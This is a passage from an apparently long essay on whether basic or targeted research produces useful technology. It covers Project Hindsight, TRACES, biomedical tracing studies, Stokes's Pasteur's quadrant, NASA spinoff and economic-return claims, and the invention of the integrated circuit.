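Much of the original dispute was about who should control public money, a question that no study of past inventions can settle. But Bush also made a factual claim, that new technology depends on research done without any use in mind. Researchers could test that claim by tracing technologies back to the research they came from.

### Project Hindsight

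The US Department of Defense tried this first. It funded a great deal of science, but some officials doubted that the research improved its weapons. In 1965 it started Project Hindsight, led by the physicist Chalmers Sherwin and Colonel Raymond Isenson, who published a summary in the journal *Science* in 1967. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published Isenson's full account, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

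Teams of scientists and engineers, mostly from the department, examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Most of the 20 had a predecessor that did roughly the same job, and each team looked for science or technology that the predecessor had not used. The team asked the engineers who had used each idea where they got it, then traced it back through people and documents to its originator. The teams had about three months for each system.

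The teams counted "research or exploratory development events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested whether it was feasible. Isenson wanted each event to be brief enough to fall under a single manager or funding policy. The teams documented 710 events, which he estimated to be a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science was research directed at a practical problem. Undirected science, which aimed only to extend knowledge, accounted for two events, or 0.3% of the total. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet a requirement of a particular system. Over 85% of the technology events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

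One check suggests that these proportions did not depend much on who did the tracing. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo. One documented almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events, and the two lists had much the same mix of funders, costs and research organisations. Because both teams followed the same rules, the check can't reveal an error in the rules themselves.

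The funding records also provide a rough test of how much weapons designers gained from other people's research. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1946 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If designers had drawn evenly on all this research, about 40% of the useful knowledge would have come from the other funders, but 95% came from work the department had supported directly or indirectly.

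That is a poor return from research meant for other purposes, but there are reasons to discount the finding. The teams knew the department's laboratories best. The Minuteman II team found that companies readily supplied records of their contributions, while universities and government laboratories had less time and motivation to do so. The department also funded some research without a particular weapon in mind, so the source of a project's funding doesn't always show its goal.

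A 1966 preview of the findings caused an uproar. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that an early draft had called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After the NSF and the White House science office expressed concern, the authors changed the passage to say that science had contributed most when the effort was "oriented". Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* (1967) describes several scientists responding "as if motherhood itself had been impugned". The reaction puzzled officials in Washington, because Sherwin and Isenson had excluded prewar discoveries and the general knowledge that every scientist and engineer uses.

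### TRACES

The NSF, which mainly funded basic research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* covered five innovations: the oral contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds then common in computer memories) and matrix isolation (a technique in which chemists trap unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

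For each innovation, the researchers charted the key events in its history and sorted them into three classes. Nonmission research sought knowledge "without special regard for its application". Mission-oriented research gathered information for a specific application before anyone had built a prototype. Development and application covered prototypes and engineering design. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, 20% were mission-oriented and 10% were development. The researchers concluded that all five innovations originated in nonmission research.

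| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on older ones | 5 new civilian technologies |
| How far back | Mostly to 1945, with some science from 1935 | To the 1850s |
| Where counting stopped | After the system's development | When the innovation first appeared |
| What counted as free inquiry | Research outside any programme that a mission agency coordinated | Research without special regard for its application |
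| Share of events from free inquiry | 0.3% | About 70% |

### How the two studies reached opposite answers

The most obvious difference is how far back the researchers looked. The contraceptive pill counts as the product of targeted research if its history starts in the early 1950s, when Gregory Pincus began looking for a hormonal contraceptive with money from supporters of birth control. But the chemists who isolated the hormone progesterone in 1934 had other aims.

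TRACES provides the data to estimate this effect. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, about 70% of its nonmission events had happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. A 20-year limit would leave about 21 of the nonmission events and 12 of the mission-oriented ones. If all 10 development events fell within the limit, 43 events would remain, and nonmission research's share would fall from 70% to about 49%, still far above 0.3%.

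The choice of cases explains some of the rest. The Hindsight teams counted only what a new system had and its predecessor lacked, so they left out any knowledge common to both. The newer howitzer, for example, needed only five to seven events, including better steel and a way to weld aluminium, which were unlikely to involve much new physics. Isenson himself thought the first atomic bomb would have given a different result, because a small number of discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists seemed to account for it. The TRACES researchers chose innovations that had no close predecessor, which made early discoveries more likely to appear.

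The two studies also stopped counting at different points. Many Hindsight events took place after engineers had begun to develop the weapon, including about 41% of those for the Lance missile and 60% of those for Minuteman II. The TRACES researchers stopped when an innovation first appeared, leaving out later improvements, which tend to be engineering. This difference has little effect on Hindsight's result. Even if half of its events came during development, and leaving them out removed neither of the two undirected events, the undirected share would rise only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

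How finely the researchers divide history into events can matter far more. Suppose a device depends on one discovery in physics and 40 engineering improvements. If each improvement counts as an event, physics accounts for one event out of 41, or about 2%. If a historian groups the improvements into two stages, physics accounts for one out of three. The Hindsight method produced many small events, with a median cost of about $45,000 for technology events and $60,000 for science events.

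Isenson gave every event the same weight. He argued that a transistor would be useless in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts were large and heavy, so each advance was equally necessary. This is reasonable within a single system, and Isenson accepted that equal weights made sense only there. The transistor was also useful in thousands of other devices, while a better part for one missile might have no other use.

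Finally, the two studies defined free inquiry differently. Hindsight's undirected research consisted mostly of small projects by one or two university scientists outside any larger programme. Its most important scientific events were in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew exactly what problems engineers faced, so the Hindsight teams called it directed. A TRACES team might have called some of it nonmission because it had no specific application, though each TRACES team made its own judgement. But even if every scientific event in Hindsight had been classed as nonmission, the nonmission share of all its events would have risen only to 9%.

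None of these choices explains the whole difference alone, but together they could. Each sponsor also got an answer that suited it, since the Defense Department could defend research tied to its own needs and the NSF could defend research not tied to anyone's. Neither group necessarily cheated, because a military manager naturally asks what recent work made a new missile better than the last one, while a science agency asks where the whole technology came from.

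The two studies largely agree on timing. In TRACES, nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. In Hindsight, directed science reached a weapon after a median of nine years, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. Isenson also wrote that undirected research had been immensely valuable over 50 years or longer. He thought the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the weapons he studied would far outnumber the recent events. He added that undirected research had trained the scientists and engineers who later did the directed work, a benefit his method could not count.

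### The sources of clinical advances

The argument continued in medicine. In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps traced the origins of the ten advances in treating heart and lung disease that specialists had voted the most important of the previous 30 years, including open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Comroe and Dripps listed the knowledge each advance had required and, with help from consultants, selected 529 key articles that had supplied it.

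They reported that 41% of these articles came from researchers who had shown no interest in a clinical problem at the time. They also classed 62% of the articles as basic research, meaning research into how something in biology, chemistry or physics works. The two figures differ because basic research can have a clinical purpose. A physiologist may study how the kidney handles salt because she wants to treat high blood pressure. About 25% of the articles were basic research with a clinical purpose, and about 37% were basic research without one.

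Supporters of basic research cited these results for decades, although the results depended heavily on the judgement of two men who favoured such research. The two men had no fixed rule for deciding which articles were "key", so another team could not easily check their selection. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the work in *Basic Research and Health* (2003) and concluded that the method was not repeatable.

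They replaced it with a method that started from papers on each advance and followed the references back through earlier papers. They applied this method to advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. Basic research made up 2% to 21% of the work they found, far below the 1976 figures.

Comroe and Dripps may still be right about heart and lung disease, because the newer study covered a different field and relied on references, which have their own bias. Authors stop citing the source of knowledge once it reaches the textbooks, so citations tend to miss the oldest and most general discoveries. A doctor who writes about oxygen treatment for premature babies, for example, has no reason to cite the discovery of oxygen. Experts who choose key articles from memory are likely to err in the other direction, because they remember famous discoveries better than routine improvements. How much basic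 research has contributed to medicine therefore remains uncertain, and the best-known estimate is weaker than its frequent use suggests.

### Pasteur's quadrant

Donald Stokes thought the dispute rested on a mistaken picture of research. Bush had encouraged policymakers to imagine a line with basic research at one end and applied research at the other, so that moving towards one meant moving away from the other. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions, whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researchers have a use in mind.

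| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Careful study of particular facts, such as the markings of birds | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr developed a model of the atom to understand matter and had no product in mind. Edison wanted a commercial system of electric lighting and had little interest in explaining the physics. In the 1880s he noticed that a current could cross the vacuum inside a light bulb. He patented a device based on the effect but did not work out its cause. Two decades later, John Ambrose Fleming used the effect to make the first vacuum tube, which became a basic component of radio. Edison had made the necessary observation but left its most valuable use to someone else, much as in Merton's cases of "serendipity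 lost".

Pasteur did basic and applied research at once. In 1856 a manufacturer in Lille who made alcohol from beet juice asked him why some batches were going bad. Pasteur found that living microorganisms caused fermentation, and that some of them could survive without oxygen. His results helped manufacturers control their product and also changed biology, so placing the work on Bush's line between basic and applied research would mean ignoring half of it.

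Stokes thought governments should fund more of this use-inspired basic research. His scheme also makes sense of some results that looked contradictory. The 25% of articles that Comroe and Dripps classed as both basic and clinically motivated belong in Pasteur's quadrant, as does much of the science in Hindsight. Defenders of both free inquiry and planning can claim this work, since it is basic research with a goal. Alignment research that aims to explain how a model arrives at its answers also belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, while research that adjusts a model until its behaviour improves is closer to Edison's quadrant.

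### Does the type of research predict the results?

Stokes's classification does not show which kind of research produces more. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018), by Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, compares nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between 2010 and 2015. The department mostly keeps basic and applied research in separate offices, but ARPA-E, an agency it opened in 2009 to fund high-risk energy technology, works across that boundary. Awards from ARPA-E were more likely than similar awards from other offices to produce both a scientific paper and a patent.

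This fits Stokes's view that one project can pursue both understanding and use, but it does not show that combining the two caused the higher output. ARPA-E also gives its programme managers unusual freedom to choose projects and end those that go badly, and it may attract different applicants.

A much larger study found that grants for basic research and grants for applied research were about equally likely to produce a paper that a company's patent later cited. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), by Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, followed more than 365,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 31% produced such a paper, while fewer than one in ten led directly to a patent.

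That result is awkward for both sides of the postwar dispute. The applied grants should have done clearly better if applied research were the only reliable route to useful inventions, and the basic grants should have if inventions depended mainly on research without a practical aim. The earlier finding that targeted NIH calls had slightly more spillover than other grants is consistent with this, since a stated goal did not seem to prevent other uses. But because NIH exists to improve health, even its basic grants go to areas with some plausible connection to medicine. The comparison is therefore mostly between Pasteur's quadrant and its neighbours, and it is weak evidence about fields such as cosmology.

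Stokes's scheme also has problems because it depends on motives, which may differ among the people involved in a project. A student may want to understand a protein while her supervisor hopes to find a drug and the funder wants to reduce cancer deaths. The sociologist Jane Calvert found in interviews published in 2006 that scientists and policymakers use the label "basic research" flexibly, partly because it can help them win funding or protect their freedom. Motives also change as a project develops. Narayanamurti and Toluwalogo Odumosu argued in *Cycles of Invention and Discovery* (2016) that research moves back and forth between making new things and finding new knowledge, so fixed categories can obscure how each leads to the other.

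Like Hindsight and TRACES, Stokes's examples of Bohr, Edison and Pasteur have the further weakness of including only successes. Many other people have tried to solve an industrial problem and explain nature at the same time, and most of their names are unknown.

### What backward tracing can and cannot show

Tracing a technology back to the earlier results it used can refute some strong claims. TRACES included many discoveries by people with no application in mind, so useful technology does not come only from planned research. Most of the events in the Hindsight record began with a practical problem, so engineers do not simply wait for scientists to make discoveries and then apply them. Isenson also found that weapons usually improved because engineers combined dozens of advances, and sometimes more than a hundred, rather than because of a single breakthrough.

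A funder needs to know how often each type of research produces something useful, which requires counting the projects that didn't. Suppose that, of 100 useful discoveries, 95 came from targeted projects and 5 from free inquiry. If there were 9,500 targeted projects and 100 free ones, 1% of the targeted projects succeeded, against 5% of the free ones. With different numbers of projects, targeted research could have the higher success rate. Tracing discoveries back to their origins doesn't show how many projects of each type there were.

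Hindsight's cost figures suggest how much spending a study like this can leave out. If each of the 710 events had cost the median amount for its type, the total would have been about $33 million, or about 0.3% of the $10 billion that the Defense Department spent on science and technology over most of the same period. The real share was probably higher, because a few expensive events can raise the average far above the median, and the teams found only some of the events behind the 20 systems they studied. Much of the remaining money surely went to useful work on other weapons, but the study does not show how much of it produced nothing.

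Isenson decided not to study failures, partly because he found them hard to define. A test that disproves an idea may be as useful as one that confirms it, and a project without a result may just be unfinished. He gave the example of the Navaho, a long-range missile that never entered service. When the Hindsight teams traced the guidance systems, onboard computers and rocket engines of later weapons, they repeatedly found that the work had begun on the Navaho. Tracing backward from successful weapons can therefore identify a failed project that turned out to be valuable, but it misses failed projects that contributed nothing to later weapons. Someone who judged failed projects by those in the Hindsight study would conclude that they nearly always produce byproducts.

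Tracing a technology back to earlier research also doesn't show what would have happened without those researchers. The makers of the contraceptive pill needed to know about progesterone, but four research groups isolated the hormone independently in 1934. If any one of them had lost its funding, the others would have supplied the same knowledge within months.

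## Do NASA's spinoff claims hold up?

NASA, the American space agency, has published an annual collection of its spinoffs since 1976. *Spinoff 2026* (2026), the 50th edition, reports that the series has featured more than 2,400 commercial technologies, or about 48 a year. The latest examples include an implantable heart monitor, carbon-capture equipment for breweries and an alloy for 3D-printed engine parts.

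NASA defines a spinoff broadly. A product qualifies if it was designed for NASA's own use and a company later sold it, which is what most people mean by the word. It also qualifies if the company used NASA data or software, or if NASA staff helped significantly with design or testing. A successful business started by a former NASA employee can also count if the founder gained the relevant expertise at the agency.

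Many of these spinoffs are not unplanned byproducts. NASA includes products from its small-business research contracts, which are partly meant to give companies something to sell. One company in the 2026 edition has used satellite data for four decades to guide sport fishermen. NASA may not have had fishing in mind, but it runs Earth-observing satellites so that people can use the data.

The edition also features nitinol, a nickel-titanium alloy that returns to its original shape after bending. A US Navy laboratory discovered its properties in 1959. NASA sponsored extensive tests in the late 1960s and published a paper on the alloy in 1972. A Pennsylvania manufacturer later used that paper to develop its own nitinol for medical devices. NASA describes this history openly, and its data were evidently useful. But the total of 2,400 doesn't show how many entries are NASA inventions and how many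 are inventions from elsewhere that NASA helped develop. The companies supply the information, and NASA disclaims responsibility for any misrepresentation in it.

### Spinoffs and jobs

Separately from its spinoff claims, NASA announced in October 2024 that its activities had generated $75.6 billion in economic output in the 2023 fiscal year, supported 304,803 jobs and produced $9.5 billion in taxes. A centre at the University of Illinois at Chicago did the calculations, and NASA still cited the output figure on its website in May 2026. The output is about three times the agency's budget for that year, which was $25.4 billion according to Space.com's *NASA generated $76 billion for US economy in 2023, report says*. This ratio does not measure the return on space research.

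The figure mostly reflects spending. When NASA pays a company to build a rocket, the company buys parts, its suppliers buy metal, and the workers at all these firms spend their wages. Economic output here is the total of everyone's sales, so it counts the same metal more than once. If a supplier sells $60 of metal to a manufacturer that turns it into a $100 part, output is $160, although the part is worth only $100.

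Other government spending has similar effects. The economist Michael Evans compared two forecasts of the American economy for 1975 in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (1976), which NASA commissioned from his firm, Chase Econometric Associates. In one forecast, NASA spent an extra $1 billion and the rest of the government spent $1 billion less. Inflation-adjusted gross national product (GNP), the value of what a country's residents produce in a year, was the same in both. Manufacturing had about 20,000 more jobs in the forecast with extra NASA spending, because aircraft and missile makers added more jobs than other manufacturers lost.

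Spinoffs could have a more lasting effect, because people can keep using a new technology after the spending stops. NASA's 2024 announcement describes spinoffs separately, as a benefit "beyond dollars and jobs", so the $75.6 billion figure is not evidence about their value.

### Teflon, Velcro, Tang and the phone camera

The products that people most often credit to NASA came from elsewhere. DuPont discovered Teflon in 1938, 20 years before NASA existed, according to Invention & Technology's *Nasa Spinoffs* (2008). NASA later used it to coat fibres in space suits. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral invented Velcro in the 1940s after using a microscope to see how burrs had caught in his dog's fur, according to the Museum of Flight's *Debunking NASA Space Spin-off Myths*. Tang, a powdered orange drink, was already on sale when astronauts took it into space, and sold much better once the public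 associated it with them.

NASA was a customer for all three products and for the space pen, which Paul Fisher developed with his own money and sold to the agency at $2.95 each. A famous customer can help a manufacturer a great deal, but the benefit comes from publicity rather than research.

The image sensor in a phone camera, which NASA lists among its standout spinoffs, is a much better example. In the early 1990s Eric Fossum, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was trying to make spacecraft cameras smaller. These cameras used charge-coupled devices, in which light releases electrons in each pixel. Moving the electrons from pixel to pixel to an amplifier at the edge of the chip takes a lot of power, and radiation in space can damage the chip so that electrons get lost on the way.

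Fossum's team put an amplifier in every pixel, so the electrons no longer had to cross the chip. They built the sensor with CMOS, the standard process for making computer chips, which let them put the camera's other circuits on the same piece of silicon. In 1995 Fossum and several colleagues founded Photobit to sell the technology. Phone makers turned out to need small, low-power sensors too.

Other organisations were working on the same idea as NASA. Japanese companies had put amplifiers in pixels in the 1980s, and engineers from the University of Edinburgh started a company in 1990 to make CMOS cameras. Shrinking transistors also made it easier to fit an amplifier into each pixel. Someone would therefore probably have developed a good CMOS camera without NASA, but having one even a year earlier could be worth a lot for a product that sells in such large numbers.

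### Seven dollars for every dollar

Examples like this cannot show whether spinoffs repay the cost of a space programme. As the Apollo Moon programme wound down, NASA's budget fell and Congress began to ask what economic return it could expect from further spending. Economists working for the agency tried to estimate that return. The consultant Henry Hertzfeld reviewed their studies in the mid-1980s in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment* and found none accurate or complete enough to settle policy questions.

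The Midwest Research Institute produced the first overall estimate in 1971. It started with the growth in national productivity and subtracted the part that extra capital and labour could explain, then the estimated effects of education, health, working hours, population changes and economies of scale. It attributed the remainder to research and used a regression to relate that remainder to past research spending. It concluded that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about $7 for every dollar.

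The estimate actually covered all American research, public and private. The institute scaled the total return down by NASA's share of the spending, assuming that NASA's research was as productive as everyone else's. If NASA had done a tenth of the country's research and none of it had any economic use, while the other nine tenths returned $7.78 per dollar, the average would still have been $7 per dollar, and the institute would have credited NASA with that return.

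The estimate could also be wrong for research as a whole. It would have counted productivity gains from better management as part of the return, even when they involved no research. On the other hand, the institute assumed that research stops producing returns after 18 years. Hertzfeld objects that knowledge does not expire, since later researchers build on it, so this assumption would make the estimate too low.

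### Fourteen dollars for every dollar

Evans tried to measure NASA's effect directly. He first estimated the rate of technological progress for each year, meaning the growth in potential output that more labour and capital could not explain. He then looked for factors that accounted for its changes between 1960 and 1974. His final equation had this form:

γ = constant + 0.426N + 0.074sR + 0.031M − 0.157C

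Here γ is the rate of technological progress, N is NASA's research spending as a share of GNP, and R is the same share for all other research. Both N and R use spending from two to seven years earlier, with the most weight on the fifth year. M measures the shift towards high-technology industries, and C measures how close the economy was to full capacity, each compared with its average. The factor s adjusts the effect of other research for spare capacity and equals 1 when spare capacity is average.

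At that point, the equation implies that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research. Evans thought general research in high-technology fields might spill over more than work on a particular product, but a difference that large is hard to believe when the other research included most of the country's work on computers, chemicals and drugs.

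He used the equation to work out what would happen if NASA spent an extra $1 billion on research in 1975. GNP would not rise until 1979, when it would be $0.26 billion higher, and the annual gain would reach $4.26 billion in 1984. The gains up to 1984 add up to $14 billion, which gives the ratio of 14 to 1. If the 1984 gain continued indefinitely, the investment would have an annual rate of return of 43%.

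Evans also entered these productivity gains into Chase's model of the whole economy. This time he assumed that NASA spent an extra $1 billion every year from 1975 to 1984, in 1958 prices. Two very different figures for the benefit, $23 billion and $83 billion, both come from this forecast.

| Benefit | Extra NASA spending | What the benefit includes |
|---|---|---|
| $14 billion | $1 billion, in 1975 only | Productivity gains up to 1984 |
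| $23 billion | $1 billion a year for ten years | The gain in GNP in 1984 alone |
| $83 billion | $1 billion a year for ten years | The gains in GNP in all ten years |

In this forecast, GNP was $2.1 billion higher in the first year and $23.3 billion higher in the tenth. The ten annual gains add up to $83.6 billion, which Hertzfeld reports as $83 billion, or 8.3 times the $10 billion in extra spending. The tenth-year gain depends on the extra spending in earlier years too, so dividing it by a single year's $1 billion, for a ratio of 23 to 1, would overstate the return.

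### Why the estimate fell apart

All of these figures rest on an equation that Evans estimated from 15 annual observations. He used them to fit a constant and four coefficients and to choose the pattern of delays. Hertzfeld reports that Chase tried about 60 versions and picked the one that seemed best, without documenting the criteria well. If 60 unrelated tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 95%. The risk was smaller here because the versions were closely related, but an equation chosen this way is likely to look more reliable than it is.

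Evans, however, said he had run the 60 equations to test changes that critics suggested, and that NASA's effect was similar even in the version least favourable to it. That makes it less likely that he chose an equation that happened to favour NASA, but all 60 used much the same short period. NASA's budget rose steeply until the mid-1960s and then fell, while American productivity grew faster in the 1960s than in the early 1970s. Anything else that rose and fell at about the same time could have produced a similar result.

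NASA's research was also too small to detect easily in national statistics, since it amounted to about 0.25% of GNP, less than the margin of error in GNP itself. Hertzfeld found that the equation's results depended mainly on capacity use rather than research.

Senator Proxmire asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, to review the study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) called the study useful as exploratory research but found that Chase had not convincingly proved benefits as large as it claimed. The review focused on the figure of $23 billion, of which $21 billion came from better technology and productivity and the rest from the stimulus of government spending.

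In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the analysis with a longer run of data. Chase could not repeat it exactly because all the original statistics had since changed, and some of the variables turned out not to measure what they were supposed to. After minor corrections to the data, the estimated effect of NASA research on productivity was not statistically different from zero. This removed the main evidence for the ratio of 14 to 1, but it does not show that the research had no economic value, since the method might have missed even a large return.

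The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had similar trouble in 1980 when it tried to measure NASA's effect on individual industries. The estimated effect on labour productivity was positive in 3 industries, indistinguishable from zero in 16 and negative in 33. Space research is very unlikely to have made workers less productive in 33 industries. The Bureau pointed out that its data ran from the peak of a business cycle to the bottom of one, and that changes in NASA's capital stock happened to run counter to changes in labour productivity over those years. Coincidences of timing like these can also produce implausible gains.

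The ratios outlasted the research behind them. Hertzfeld noted that some people still associated "14 to 1" with NASA several years after the attempt to repeat the research failed. Much later, a critic in NASA Watch's *NASA Economic Math* complained that the agency would not explain a public claim about $4 returned to the economy.

### Studies that started from successes

Other economists estimated the value of particular technologies. In 1975 the consulting firm Mathematica studied four that NASA had helped develop: insulation for very cold liquids, gas turbines, integrated circuits and NASTRAN, a computer program that engineers use to test whether structures will bear a load. Mathematica assumed that all four would have existed without NASA, so it tried to measure only the benefit of having them sooner. It estimated this benefit at $7 billion for 1975 to 1984, in 1975 prices. NASA's total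 spending in 1975 was $3.2 billion.

Counting only the time saved is the right way to treat the counterfactual, although it requires an estimate of that time. But Mathematica did not calculate what the technologies had cost NASA, because the work was spread over many projects and private companies had paid for some of it. It also chose technologies that had succeeded. Its $7 billion is therefore an estimate of what four successful technologies were worth, and cannot be used to calculate the return on NASA's research.

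A related firm, Mathtech, did include costs when it studied nine of the more successful products from NASA's technology transfer programme in 1977. Research on the movement of trains had benefits worth 3 times its costs. The ratio was 4 for a heart pacemaker, 41 for a laser tool for removing cataracts and 340 for a zinc-rich coating. The average of the nine ratios is 54, but the median is 8, because the coating's ratio makes up most of their sum.

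Mathtech counted the cost of adapting each technology and bringing it to market, but not the cost of the original research, which it reasoned NASA would have paid for anyway because its missions required it. The ratios are therefore relevant to deciding whether to keep the transfer programme. Someone deciding whether to fund the missions would have to count their cost too, unless the missions were worth paying for without the spinoffs.

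In 1989, the Chapman Research Group made the largest study of this kind. It contacted companies behind technologies featured in *Spinoff* between 1978 and 1986, and added up about $21.6 billion in sales and savings. The sample came from NASA's own list of successes, and most of the total was sales. If a hospital buys a $500 monitor based on NASA technology instead of a $480 rival, the full $500 counts as sales, even if the monitor is only slightly better.

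Hertzfeld says analysts usually select "only the 'winners'" because an agency like NASA develops far more technologies than anyone has time to study. Advocates then present the results as typical of the whole programme. These analyses omit the failures and any harmful side effects of the successes.

### How often NASA's inventions reached the market

NASA's patent records better show how often its research led to products, because they include inventions that nobody used. Hertzfeld examined 3,512 inventions that NASA patented between 1959 and 1979. Companies had licensed 218 of them and brought 54 into commercial use, or 1.5% of all those he examined. He counted an invention as in commercial use if a company had put it on sale or used it in production, whether or not it made a profit.

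Hertzfeld considered 1.5% misleadingly low. NASA patented many inventions for reasons other than their commercial potential, and it did not sue American companies that used them without permission, so some uses never entered the records. He preferred to divide the 54 by the 197 inventions that companies had licensed non-exclusively, which gives 27%. But companies had already taken an interest in those inventions, so the 1.5% is a better starting point for estimating how often a patented NASA invention became a product, though it is probably too low.

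Contractors did better with their own inventions. The government normally owned whatever a contractor invented while working for NASA, but a contractor could ask the agency to give up its rights. Between 1961 and 1975, about 21% of the inventions for which NASA gave up its rights reached commercial use. A sample of 87 such inventions took an average of 5.2 years to go from the first NASA funding to the first commercial use. Contractors presumably asked for the rights to inventions they thought they could sell, which would help explain the higher rate.

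Companies could also benefit from NASA's research without licensing anything. In 1978 the Denver Research Institute questioned 358 people who had asked NASA for technical information about its innovations. Slightly under half reported a benefit, and the benefits were modest. Of those who benefited, 61% said they had learned about a new process or product sooner than they otherwise would have, and 14% reported lower costs. Only one user reported higher revenue.

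A study for the European Space Agency found that contractors gained more from experience than from new technology. Economists at the Louis Pasteur University in Strasbourg surveyed over 80% of the agency's contractors and estimated benefits of 2.7 times the value of the contracts. Improvements in workers' skills accounted for about 35% of the benefits and technological gains for 22%. Better management and new business made up the rest. About two thirds of the benefits arose in the companies' other activities, where employees could apply what they had learned. But the companies supplied the estimates, and the economists did not estimate what the same engineers would have achieved on other projects.

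### The space race and American manufacturing

*Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth*, by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, first released in 2023, revisits the question with modern methods. It compares manufacturing across American counties and industries over several decades, before, during and after the race to the Moon. A simple comparison could have been misleading, because NASA may have given contracts to places that were already growing or had influential politicians.

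To get around this, Kantor and Whalley looked for places that had relevant skills before the space race began. They compared the text of older American patents with declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. If inventors in a county had already worked on similar technology, local firms were well placed to win NASA contracts once the United States decided to compete. The timing of that decision depended on rivalry with the Soviet Union rather than on the county's economic prospects. If these places then grew faster than others, the space programme is a likely cause.

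Kantor and Whalley found that NASA contractors' research increased the value of manufacturing output, employment and investment in local space-related industries. The national effects were about as large as the local ones, which suggests that the programme did more than move activity around the country, although some of the workers had come from elsewhere.

The effects were also about as large as those of government spending that had nothing to do with research. If space research had generated large spinoffs on top of the usual effects of spending, these industries should have gained more. The study is much stronger evidence than the ratios from the 1970s, because it compares many places and uses a source of variation that did not depend on local prospects. But it covers manufacturing in space-related industries, and spinoffs can appear almost anywhere, so it would probably miss most of the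 benefit of a new medical device or a better weather forecast.

### What would have happened without NASA

One objection to counting spinoffs as a return on space research is that others would soon have invented most of them. The CMOS sensor and the Denver survey both suggest that NASA often saved people time, and Mathematica assumed this in its approach. No one has made a similar estimate for a representative sample of NASA's inventions, so the number of years the agency typically saved is unknown.

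Another objection is opportunity cost, since a government that wants better medical devices can fund research on them directly. Kantor and Whalley's comparison partly supports this objection, because NASA's spending did not stand out from other government spending. Economists in the 1970s and 1980s also reported higher returns on private research than on government research. Hertzfeld considers these comparisons unfair, because companies choose projects for profit and governments do not, and because national accounts record government research as current spending with no future return.

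Defenders of NASA reply that the extreme requirements of space missions force engineers to find solutions no company would pay for. A commercial camera maker in 1990 had little reason to worry about cosmic radiation or to save every gram. Space agencies can also support a technology while it is too expensive for anyone else. Nitinol was so difficult to make that aerospace companies were the manufacturer's only customers for a while, and medical companies came later.

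An attempt to purify drugs in orbit shows that a project can produce spinoffs even when its original plan is in trouble. In 1980 the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas and the drug company Johnson & Johnson agreed with NASA to try purifying drugs on the space shuttle by electrophoresis, which separates substances with an electric field. Johnson & Johnson withdrew in 1985, and Hertzfeld doubted that the project would ever be a good investment by normal business standards. But he reports that it had led to significantly better electrophoresis machines for use on Earth. He also thought that if the project produced a valuable drug, companies would have a strong incentive to find a cheaper way to make it on Earth.

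These cases make the reply plausible, but defenders chose them after the fact, like the other success stories. Patent records offer a rough test. If extreme requirements were the main source of spinoffs, the companies building rockets and spacecraft should have produced a large share. Their industry, transportation equipment, received about 60% of NASA's spending but accounted for only 7.3% of the contractors' inventions that reached commercial use under the waiver system. Makers of electrical machinery, communications equipment and instruments accounted for over 69%. Rocket builders sell mainly to governments and have less use for patents, which may explain part of the gap. Still, contractors found commercial uses most often in fields that already had many other customers, where companies also had the most reason to do the research without NASA.

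## Did military research pay off in civilian life?

The American armed forces have spent more on research than NASA, and for longer, so they have had more chances to produce something useful to civilians. A standard example is the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many electronic components on a single piece of material such as silicon. The armed forces, which did not invent the chip, mattered mainly because they bought chips in bulk when almost nobody else would.

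### Who invented the chip

In 1948 Bell Labs announced the transistor, a small and reliable replacement for the vacuum tube. Engineers could then design equipment with thousands of components, but workers had to join them by hand, and one bad joint could disable a whole machine. The armed forces wanted electronics small and sturdy enough for missiles and paid for several attempts at a solution. The Army backed a system of tiny, stackable components in a standard shape.

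Jack Kilby worked for Texas Instruments, a contractor on the Army's project, and thought the Army's approach was wrong. In 1958 he made a whole circuit from one piece of semiconductor, the material used in transistors. Workers still had to wire its parts together by hand, which the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* calls the design's most critical manufacturing problem. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor solved that problem and filed for a patent in July 1959. Both companies funded this work themselves, and the chip soon made the Army's stacks obsolete.

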